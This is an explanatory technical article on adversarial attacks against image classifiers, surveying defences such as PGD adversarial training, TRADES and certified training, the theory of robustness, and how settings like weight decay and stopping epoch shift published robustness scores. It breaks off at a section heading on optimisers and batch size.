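# Hyperparameter sensitivity and computational cost of neural network defences against adversarial attack

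## Adversarial attacks, defences and the settings behind a robustness score

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the picture that makes the label wrong, though a person would not notice the change. Since 2013 researchers have proposed many defences, most of which change how the network trains, and they rank these defences by the share of attacked images that the network still labels correctly. That share also depends on routine training choices that any network needs. A defended network usually takes several times as much computation to train as an undefended one.

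Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" for images altered to make a network misclassify them. They took an image that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and ran an optimiser to find the smallest change that would produce that label. The search succeeded for every image on every network they studied. In one figure, a network labels unrelated photographs "ostrich" after changes too faint to see. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. When random noise made handwritten digits hardly readable, the network still classified about half of them correctly.

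### The perturbation radius and the two accuracies

Call the network f, the clean image x and its correct label y. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, define an adversarial example x′ by two conditions:

f(x′) ≠ y and d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here d is a measure of distance and ε is the perturbation radius, the largest change the attacker may make. For images, d is usually the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks usually work with those numbers divided by 255. A radius of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker independently shift every red, green and blue value by up to 8 levels in either direction, so a value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128.

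*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a widely used public leaderboard, keeps to radii small enough, such as 8 rather than 30, that the right label should stay the same everywhere inside them. It describes robustness at such a radius as necessary but not sufficient, since an attacker who distorts the picture's geometry or shifts its colours can fall outside the definition. Within that definition, the leaderboard assumes a strong attacker who knows the whole network, including its weights (the numbers it has learned).

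Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation the attacker is allowed to make. In general, nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly at a useful scale, because the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently as it grows) even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues point out. Researchers instead run an attack and measure the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may miss harmful perturbations. A weak or badly configured attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is, and a robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless the attack is named.

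### CIFAR-10, ImageNet and WideResNets

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so one percentage point of test accuracy is 100 images. Each image is only 3,072 numbers, which keeps the computation for experiments manageable. ImageNet is far bigger, with more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). It is the collection used in the yearly recognition contest described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The usual radius for ImageNet is 4/255. Some smaller studies use MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs).

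The usual network is a WideResNet, a type of residual network. Residual networks consist of blocks that each add their output to their input. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, gave each block more features per layer, where others had stacked more thin blocks. In their notation, WRN-n-k has n convolutional layers and k times the original width. The blocks are divided into three equal groups, and each block has two layers. *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) gives the depth as 6N + 4 for N blocks per group, so WideResNet-28-10 has four blocks per group and WideResNet-70-16 has eleven.

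The parameter count grows linearly with depth but with the square of width. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that WideResNet-28-10 has 36 million parameters and uses 10.5 billion floating-point operations (FLOPs) for one forward pass, while WideResNet-70-16 has 266 million parameters and uses 77.6 billion FLOPs. The larger network therefore needs about seven times the compute per pass, before any attack is run.

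In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) gathered 186 defended models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The most robust one on CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-94-16, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is the field's standard test. The best undefended classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images.

### Training against the attack

Many current defences derive from adversarial training: attack the network while it trains, and train it on the results. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

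min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every δ inside the radius ε

θ stands for the weights, δ for the perturbation, and E for the average over the data. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. The formula makes most sense from the inside out. The inner maximisation is the attacker's job: hold the weights fixed and find the perturbation with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the trainer's job: change the weights so that the loss at those worst perturbations is, on average, as low as possible. If the inner maximum is close to zero for some image, no allowed perturbation of that image can fool the network.

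Solving the inner problem exactly is out of reach, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step looks like this:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y) ) ]

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, and how strongly. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each value moves up or down by the step size α. The projection Π then returns any value that is more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value.

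For the earlier pixel value of 120, with a radius of 8 and a step size of 2, the attack starts from a random point inside the radius, say 125. If the gradient points upwards, the first step gives 127 and the second gives 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. If the gradient then changes direction, the next step goes to 126. The attack updates all 3,072 numbers this way at once. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps per image in training and 20 in their hardest PGD test. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε.

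The trainer then makes an ordinary gradient update to the weights, treating the perturbed images as training data, and attacks the next batch. Danskin's theorem says that, for smooth functions, updating the weights with the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid way to lower the inner maximum. Its conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, whose loss has kinks, and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the loss still went down.

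To test how well PGD approximates the worst-case perturbation, Madry et al. restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The result is decent evidence for the networks they looked at, but it doesn't prove the conjecture, and some defences score well because their gradients mislead PGD.

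Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the failures under attack into two kinds. Either the network already gets the clean picture wrong, or it gets the picture right but the picture lies so close to a decision boundary that a perturbation within ε tips it over. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each. In the notation that Debenedetti and colleagues use, it minimises the average of

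L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the network's predicted probabilities on the perturbed image differ from those on the clean one. The penalty does not use the correct label. PGD again searches for the worst δ, but it has to start from a small random displacement because at δ = 0 the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero.

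The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues wrote as 1/λ, sets how strongly training favours robust accuracy over clean accuracy. They illustrate the extremes with a line cut into strips of width ε whose labels alternate. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors on clean points, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, but no attack makes it worse. A β near zero moves training towards the first classifier, and a very large β moves it towards the second. Practical settings fall in between. Zhang and colleagues used 1 and 6, and on CIFAR-10 the higher value lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points and raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD by about 7 points.

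Certified training calculates a provable upper bound on the loss over all allowed perturbations, instead of running an attack, and trains the network to lower that bound. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and often a loose one.

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one prediction, in the hope that a perturbation that fools one model will not fool the others. Szegedy and colleagues found that many perturbations made for one network also fool networks with different settings or training data, so the members need to be vulnerable to different perturbations. Each prediction also requires running every member.

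### Three groups of settings

A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training or testing, unlike the weights, which are learned during training. Some hyperparameters are ordinary training settings that any neural network has. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compiled these settings from 21 papers on adversarial training, all on CIFAR-10, and found little agreement.

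| Setting | What it controls | Values in the 21 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Size of each change to the weights | 0.01 to 0.3 at the start or peak |
| Weight decay | Strength of the pull of the weights towards zero at each step | 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005 |
| Batch size | Number of images behind each change to the weights | 32 to 256 |
| Training length | Number of passes through the training data (epochs) | 30 to 300 |

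The stopping epoch is another of these settings. Only two of the 21 papers deliberately stopped training early, while the rest ran the full schedule. None of these settings involves an attacker, which is perhaps why authors gave them so little attention. By contrast, *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) treats careful tuning of such settings, including weight decay, as a defence in its own right against attackers who cannot see inside the model.

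Adversarial training adds several settings: the radius, number of steps and step size of the attack used during training, and the share of adversarial examples in each batch. The TRADES weight β belongs with these because, like that share, it controls how much the perturbed images count. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2023) adds the share of training time spent on the adversarial phase, because many trainers begin with ordinary training. The training radius need not equal the test radius. Duesterwald and colleagues varied the training radius while holding the test radius fixed, at 0.3 for MNIST.

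The attack that tests the finished model has its own radius, number of steps, step size and number of random restarts. These settings affect the measured robustness but not the model itself. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under 20. Even the radius varies slightly between papers. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.031, or about 7.9 pixel levels, while others use 8.

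These groups overlap in practice. The stopping epoch is an ordinary setting, but the natural way to choose it is to attack the network during training and keep the most robust version. Debenedetti and colleagues did this with 40-step PGD on a subset of the test images, then used AutoAttack for the final score, partly to avoid tuning the choice of epoch to the attack used for that score.

### Method, tuning and price

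A robustness score depends on a defence's tuning as well as its method. Benchmarks had shown that plain adversarial training with PGD, stopped at the right epoch, matched nearly every later refinement, including TRADES. Pang and colleagues noted that the TRADES code also stopped early, so early stopping could not fully explain this result. The two implementations differed in weight decay (0.0005 against 0.0002), in the random start of the attack, and in how the batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, behaved during the attack. Differences of this sort changed robust accuracy by about 5 points, a large gap by the standards of the published rankings.

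Training a robust model also takes more computation than ordinary training. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes the earliest training on adversarial examples as impractical because of the optimisation in its inner loop. PGD made the inner loop manageable, but each step still adds a forward and a backward pass through the network, and Mendes and colleagues report an overhead of up to seven times in the models they tested. A fair comparison of two defences requires tuning both, which repeats the training run, with its overhead, for each combination of settings tried.

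## Theory: why robustness should need more data, larger models and more careful training

Robust networks take more computation to train partly because the training loop includes an attack. Several theorems suggest that they should also need more images and more parameters, and that they may have to be less accurate on clean images. Each theorem concerns a simplified problem, such as telling two clouds of random points apart, so how well it applies to a real image classifier depends on its assumptions.

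### More data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared how many training examples ordinary and robust classifiers need. Their main example has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and generates each input as

x = y·μ + σ·z

Here μ is a vector of d numbers that the learner does not know, and z is Gaussian noise. The entries of μ are around 1 in size, while the noise level σ can be as high as a constant times d^(1/4). A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 numbers, so d^(1/4) is about 7.4 and each number on its own is mostly noise.

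Even so, a single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner keeps that example as a template, multiplies it entry by entry with each new input and adds up the products. Over 3,072 entries, the small agreements between template and input accumulate and the noise largely cancels. An attacker who shifts every input entry by ε against the template can lower the total by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the template's entries. With only one example, those entries are mostly noise. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, which reduces how far the attacker can lower the total.

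Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging gives 99% robust accuracy once the number of training examples, n, reaches c′·ε²·√d, and that every learning method does little better than guessing when n is below c·ε²·√d / log d. The constants c and c′ are unspecified. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55 and log d is about 8, so robust accuracy requires between roughly 7c·ε² and 55c′·ε² examples, while clean accuracy requires one. Tuning cannot reduce the requirement below the lower limit, because with so few examples one fixed perturbation per class makes the two classes nearly indistinguishable.

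The factor of 55 does not mean that CIFAR-10 needs 55 times its 50,000 images. The result for averaging covers radii up to 1/4, and at that radius ε² = 1/16 reduces the 55 to about 3.5, not counting the unknown constant. The gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second model every entry is +1 or −1, and a classifier that first rounds each entry to the nearer value undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. A rounding layer of this kind reduced the data that robust networks needed on MNIST, where digits are close to pure black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

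Schmidt and colleagues saw signs of the same shortage in real networks. Their CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images under PGD was only 47%, about 50 points lower than in training. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. For each amount of data, they kept the best result over several training radii and network sizes, so a poor choice of either probably doesn't explain this. They did not search the other training settings in the same way.

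The extra examples may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as TRADES does. The stability part needs no labels, so unlabelled images can reduce it. However, more data can help or hurt the accuracy of robust models on clean images, according to *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), and earlier work proved that it can widen the gap between robust and standard models.

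### More parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a model must be to fit its training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. For n training points with d numbers each, and a model with p parameters, their law is

Lip(f) ≳ √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the noise in the labels. Keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 therefore takes about n·d parameters, whereas merely fitting the points takes about n.

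The law makes three assumptions. First, the labels must contain some noise, and the model must fit the data with an error below the noise level, which means memorising part of the data. Second, the model's output must depend smoothly on its parameters, which must be bounded in size. Third, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. High-dimensional Gaussian and spherical data have this property.

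The proof starts with one fixed function of Lipschitz constant L and random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry the function is nearly constant, so the chance that it matches all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for any of them to fit. Rearranging gives the law. Bubeck and Sellke also show that this parameter count is nearly the best possible, because placing a smooth bump on each training point fits every label with n(d + 1) parameters.

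For CIFAR-10, n·d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. WideResNet-28-10, with 36 million parameters, is below that threshold, and WideResNet-70-16, with 266 million, is above it. But d could instead be the number of independent ways in which images vary, which is far smaller than the number of pixel values. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If d is 40, the CIFAR-10 threshold drops to 2 million.

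Their comparison with real networks, which they call highly speculative, has the same weakness. On MNIST they take an effective dimension between 15 and 150 and predict that a robust model needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy jumped at around 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million, so the prediction is off by a factor of a few. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predict 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than any robust network of the time had. That figure is based on 14 million images and an effective dimension of a thousand or more. With the cited estimate of 40, the prediction would be about 560 million, a size that networks of the time had already reached. However, Bubeck and Sellke warn that data on a small curved surface can behave as if its dimension were larger, so 40 may be too low.

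Another mismatch is that the law limits Euclidean smoothness and training error, while published scores measure robust accuracy on test images under ℓ∞ perturbations. The law also does not apply to a model that stops training before it fits the noise, so whether it applies depends on the stopping epoch, an ordinary hyperparameter. Bubeck and Sellke name early stopping as a possible way round the law.

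Later work has relaxed the law's assumptions, including isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped that assumption for bounded data and obtained a weaker bound of order √(n/p), without the factor d that made the original law striking. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, kept the original rate under a weaker condition on the inputs, and extended the law to models with several outputs and to training examples that depend on one another. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removed the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer networks. Bubeck and Sellke had already shown that this limit is necessary for networks with three or more layers.

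These results don't guarantee that a large enough network will be robust. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) in which one simple type of model, random features, is not robust at any size, while another becomes robust at about n·d parameters. Size is at best a necessary condition, and robustness also depends on training.

### Clean accuracy against robust accuracy

Even with unlimited data, robustness can reduce clean accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved this for a dataset with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label y with probability q, say 0.95. Each of the d weak features has mean η·y and noise with standard deviation 1. For d = 3,072 and η = 3/√d, or about 0.054, a weak feature is almost useless alone, but the average of all of them gives the right label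 more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η, about 0.11, can shift the weak features enough that their average indicates the wrong class, but can hardly change the strong feature.

Tsipras and colleagues showed that a classifier with clean error e then has

robust accuracy ≤ e · q/(1 − q)

With q = 0.95 and 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%. The strong feature is wrong for 5% of inputs, and a classifier with a 1% error rate can follow it on at most a fifth of those. The attacker changes the weak features of the other 95% so that they conflict with the strong feature in the same way. The classifier therefore follows the strong feature on at most a fifth of these inputs too, which gives the limit of 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

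Researchers disagree about whether photographs resemble this dataset. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem holds because no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on its data. Such a classifier seems to exist for photographs, since people still recognise the perturbed pictures. On that view, the loss of clean accuracy comes from today's networks and training methods, and better ones could avoid it. Bubeck and Sellke's bumps give this view some support because they fit well-separated training points both exactly and smoothly, though that guarantees nothing about new images.

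Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. If so, a network that lost those features would lose accuracy even if a perfect classifier existed. In two papers from 2026, the trade-off also holds only under certain conditions. In the simple examples of *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026), higher clean accuracy lowers accuracy under perturbation when the model's robustness is below one half. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the trade-off to shortcut correlations that a model could learn to avoid, but it studies changing environments, so it applies to adversarial attacks only by analogy.

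The theorem shows only that a trade-off can be unavoidable. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard is about 6 points less accurate on clean images than the best undefended model, a gap consistent with either side of the dispute.

### Gradient and curvature

The result with the closest link to ordinary training settings concerns the shape of the loss around a single image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, approximated the loss near an image x by a quadratic function and calculated the smallest perturbation r* that changes the prediction:

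(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|gᵀu|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1)

The gradient g is the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels. The curvature ν, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, measures how fast that slope can increase, and u is the direction in which it increases fastest. The margin c is how far the loss can rise before the network gets the image wrong. When the gradient points along u, the two bounds are equal and give r* exactly. On CIFAR-10, the average alignment between the gradient and u (1 is perfect) was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning.

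Suppose c and ‖g‖ are both 1 and the gradient points along u. With no curvature, the smallest successful perturbation has length 1. The length falls to (√9 − 1)/4 = 0.5 with ν = 4 and to 1/3 with ν = 12. The loss at the clean image is the same in all three cases, so the network still labels it correctly.

Clean accuracy depends only on whether the loss at each image is below the threshold, while robust accuracy also depends on how quickly the loss rises nearby. A setting that changes the curvature can therefore change robust accuracy by several points and leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. The size of the change depends on how many test images have an r* close to ε, since those are the images whose r* crosses ε.

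Learning rate, weight decay and batch size are settings of this kind. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* collects earlier findings that a higher learning rate, or a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size, leads to flatter solutions, and that the product of learning rate and weight decay limits how strongly the output responds to the input. At a flatter solution, the loss changes less when the weights change slightly, and it tends to change less when the pixels do too. A smoother model should therefore resist attackers who probe it directly, but it should be easier to fool with perturbations made on another model.

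To test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. The penalty raised the robust accuracy of an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 from 0.0% to 36.3% under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Curvature therefore explains much of the robustness, though apparently not all of it. Clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 81.2%, so only modest changes in curvature can leave it nearly unchanged. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in adversarial training while the training loss still improves.

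The formula gives a larger r* when the gradient is smaller, but tiny gradients can also mislead PGD while the network remains easy to fool. The quadratic approximation also holds only locally. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead bounds the curvature of the whole network, which yields certified radii, and uses the bound as a training penalty, whose weight is one more hyperparameter.

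### The hardness of exact verification

A proof that no perturbation can fool the network would avoid these doubts, but finding one is hard. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks of ReLU units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with 0. They proved that deciding whether any allowed input leads to a given kind of output is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is NP-hard but a proposed input is quick to check.

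Their proof turns a classic logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three conditions to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can compute

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which is 1 if any of the three conditions holds and 0 if none does. The network adds up these values for all clauses. Its output can equal the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies every clause, so a fast method for verifying networks would also solve the puzzle fast.

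A direct search treats each ReLU as either on or off, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases to check. Katz and colleagues' solver rules out many cases early, and they used it to prove properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Each of those networks had 300 ReLUs, far fewer than image classifiers have.

Later results make an easy special case unlikely. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one layer. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, examined whether hard cases need unusually exact weights. He added random noise to every weight and proved that, under a standard assumption, no exact verifier is fast on average for every starting network. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that even estimating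 the worst-case output to within a fixed error is NP-hard for narrow networks that repeatedly process their own output. These are all worst-case results, and Soltanalian states that his does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

In practice, certified training relies on a bound that is quick to compute but may be loose. The most successful methods use interval bound propagation, which tracks a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit. If a unit computes x − x for an x between −1 and 1, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic allows anything from −2 to 2. Such errors build up through the layers, and a network trained only against the loose bound loses much of its clean accuracy.

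*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists the settings that each method of controlling that loss adds. The original method gradually raises the radius over hundreds of epochs, while a weight κ shifts the training loss from clean images to the certified bound. SABR, a later method, applies the intervals to a smaller box whose side is a fraction τ of the full box's side. MTL-IBP uses a weight α to mix the certified loss with the loss under a PGD attack. Both also use the attack settings of adversarial training.

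### From direction to size

These theorems indicate which way robustness should move, but not the size of any effect in a real network. Peter's version of the parameter law is unusual in stating all its constants, so it can be evaluated numerically. For WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with the isoperimetry constant set to 1 and the remaining quantities at their most favourable values, the law guarantees only that the Lipschitz constant is at least about 0.002, which rules out practically nothing. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, and a sharper proof would raise the bound by an unknown amount.

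The curvature bound has no unknown constants, but its gradient and curvature must be computed from the trained network, so it cannot be used to predict the effect of a new setting before training. None of the formulas include weight decay or learning rate. Measuring how much robust accuracy changes when weight decay goes from 0.0002 to 0.0005 requires training a network at each value and attacking both.

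## Controlled sweeps of training settings

A controlled sweep trains a new network at each value of one training setting, keeping the defence, architecture and test attack fixed. Differences in robust accuracy then come either from that setting or from chance. In the published sweeps of adversarial training, two ordinary settings, the stopping epoch and the strength of weight decay, have especially large effects.

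### Stopping time and learning rate

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and attacked the network throughout training with 10-step PGD at 8/255. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust accuracy on test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first drop but fell to 48.6% by epoch 200, although the network kept improving on attacked training images. Clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, so choosing between the two networks by clean accuracy alone would have favoured the less robust one. Rice and colleagues found this decline in robust accuracy, known as robust overfitting, on all four datasets they tried.

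| Dataset and radius | Best robust accuracy under PGD | At the end of training | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figure is rough because Rice and colleagues continued training a public model instead of training one from scratch, and its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of almost 9 percentage points over the last five epochs.

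To support their claim that plain adversarial training with early stopping keeps up with later refinements, Rice and colleagues compared it directly with TRADES. With the same architecture and the 20-step PGD attack from the TRADES paper, the best checkpoint (saved copy of the network) from plain adversarial training had 57.7% robust accuracy, against the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. TRADES also needed to be stopped at the right time. When Rice and colleagues ran its code to the end of a longer schedule, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

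Both of the higher figures come from the checkpoints that did best on the test images, which inflates them slightly. To measure this effect, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to choose the stopping epoch for a smaller network, a ResNet-18. The chosen checkpoint scored 53.1% on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best test score.

The learning rate had a smaller but clear effect. On ResNet-18, a starting rate of 0.3, the highest in the 21 papers that Pang and colleagues surveyed, lowered the best robust accuracy from 53.3% to 51.3%, and a rate of 0.5 lowered it to 49.0%. The rate after the first drop mattered about as much, with 0.006 giving 54.0% and 0.05 giving 50.7%. Moving the drop from epoch 100 to an epoch between 60 and 90 lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Rice and colleagues tried four smoother schedules. All of them reached a lower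 peak robust accuracy than the sudden drop, and none removed robust overfitting.

Other remedies for overfitting did not replace early stopping. Cutout, which blanks out a square in each training image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images, left ResNet-18 at about 51% at the end of training. Combined with early stopping, neither beat early stopping alone by more than 0.4 points. Doubling the width of the larger network raised its best robust accuracy by 1.4 points, far less than the 8.2 points it lost by training too long.

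Extra data was the exception. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, and the best ResNet-18 checkpoint reached 59.8% robust accuracy, which fits the theoretical results on sample size. Robust accuracy still swung by almost 10 points between epochs, so the choice of checkpoint remained important.

### Weight decay

Rice and colleagues also varied weight decay and found little to gain. The best value on their grid gave 53.6% at the best checkpoint, against 53.3% for their default of 0.0005. However, the grid rose from 0.0005, mostly in factors of ten, so it left out 0.0001 and 0.0002, which 13 of the 21 surveyed papers used. The other eight used 0.0005.

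These values look too small to matter, but the pull repeats at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, the usual optimiser, updates a weight w as follows:

v ← μ·v + (g + λ·w)

w ← w − η·v

Here g is the gradient, λ the weight decay, η the learning rate and μ the momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. A weight that receives no gradient shrinks by a fraction of about ηλ/(1 − μ) per step. With η = 0.1, μ = 0.9 and a batch size of 128, an epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 391 steps, so the weight shrinks by about 18% per epoch at λ = 0.0005 and about 4% at λ = 0.0001.

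Pang and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 at all three values for 110 epochs each, with a starting learning rate of 0.1, and kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under 10-step PGD. The table gives their results at 8/255, with TRADES added for comparison.

| Weight decay | Plain adversarial training: clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack | TRADES: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% | – |
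| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% | 53.83% |

For plain adversarial training, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increases accuracy by 0.2 points on clean images (20 of the 10,000 test images), 7.2 points under PGD and 5.8 points under AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues report the PGD gain in their abstract, as more than 7 points, but 5.8 is the safer number to quote because AutoAttack is the stronger test.

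WideResNet-34-20, which is twice as wide and has about four times the parameters, behaved the same way, gaining 5.7 points under AutoAttack. With a weight decay of 0.0002 it scored 49.0%, about 3 points less than the narrower network at 0.0005. The wider network is slightly better at equal weight decay, but comparing those two scores without checking weight decay would suggest that width harms robustness.

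Weight decay does more than delay robust overfitting. Networks with low weight decay learn faster and start to overfit sooner, so Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45 for the two smaller values, just before overfitting set in. These networks matched the clean accuracy of the network at 0.0005 but remained less robust. Plots of the decision boundary around test images showed wider margins at 0.0005, as one would expect if weight decay makes the loss smoother. In training without attacks, the three values gave similar clean accuracy, which may be why few people had studied weight decay closely.

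### TRADES with a different weight decay

A better weight decay probably helped the stopped baseline match TRADES (last two columns of the table). At equal weight decay, TRADES scores higher under AutoAttack, by 2.2 points at 0.0002 and 1.6 points at 0.0005. But with the values in the two original implementations, plain adversarial training (0.0005) scores 52.2% and TRADES (0.0002) scores 50.9%.

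Pang and colleagues report that changing weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 raises the accuracy of TRADES by about 4 points under AutoAttack and about 1 point on clean images. Their detailed results include six pairs of networks that differ only in this setting, and only one pair comes close to both figures, with gains of 3.8 and 0.95 points. Across the six pairs, the gain under AutoAttack ranges from 2.0 to 3.8 points, with an average of 2.8, and the change in clean accuracy ranges from −0.5 to +1.4 points.

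The improvement over the original TRADES network is even smaller. The network that Zhang and colleagues released scores 53.1% under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.031. Pang and colleagues' version with the higher weight decay averaged 54.3%, 1.2 points more. Their two versions with the same weight decay as the released network scored only 51.5% and 51.9%, so part of the gain from raising weight decay makes up for their copies being weaker than the original.

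A change of this size still altered the rankings. On the leaderboard for 8/255, four competing methods without extra data scored between 52.8% and 53.7%. The retrained TRADES networks scored 53.9% and 54.4%, which put TRADES, a method from 2019, back in first place.

The benefit also depends on the training method. In two forms of adversarial training that need less compute, and ran for only 15 and 24 epochs, the same change in weight decay added 1.1 and 1.4 points under AutoAttack.

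### Optimisers, batch size and minor settings

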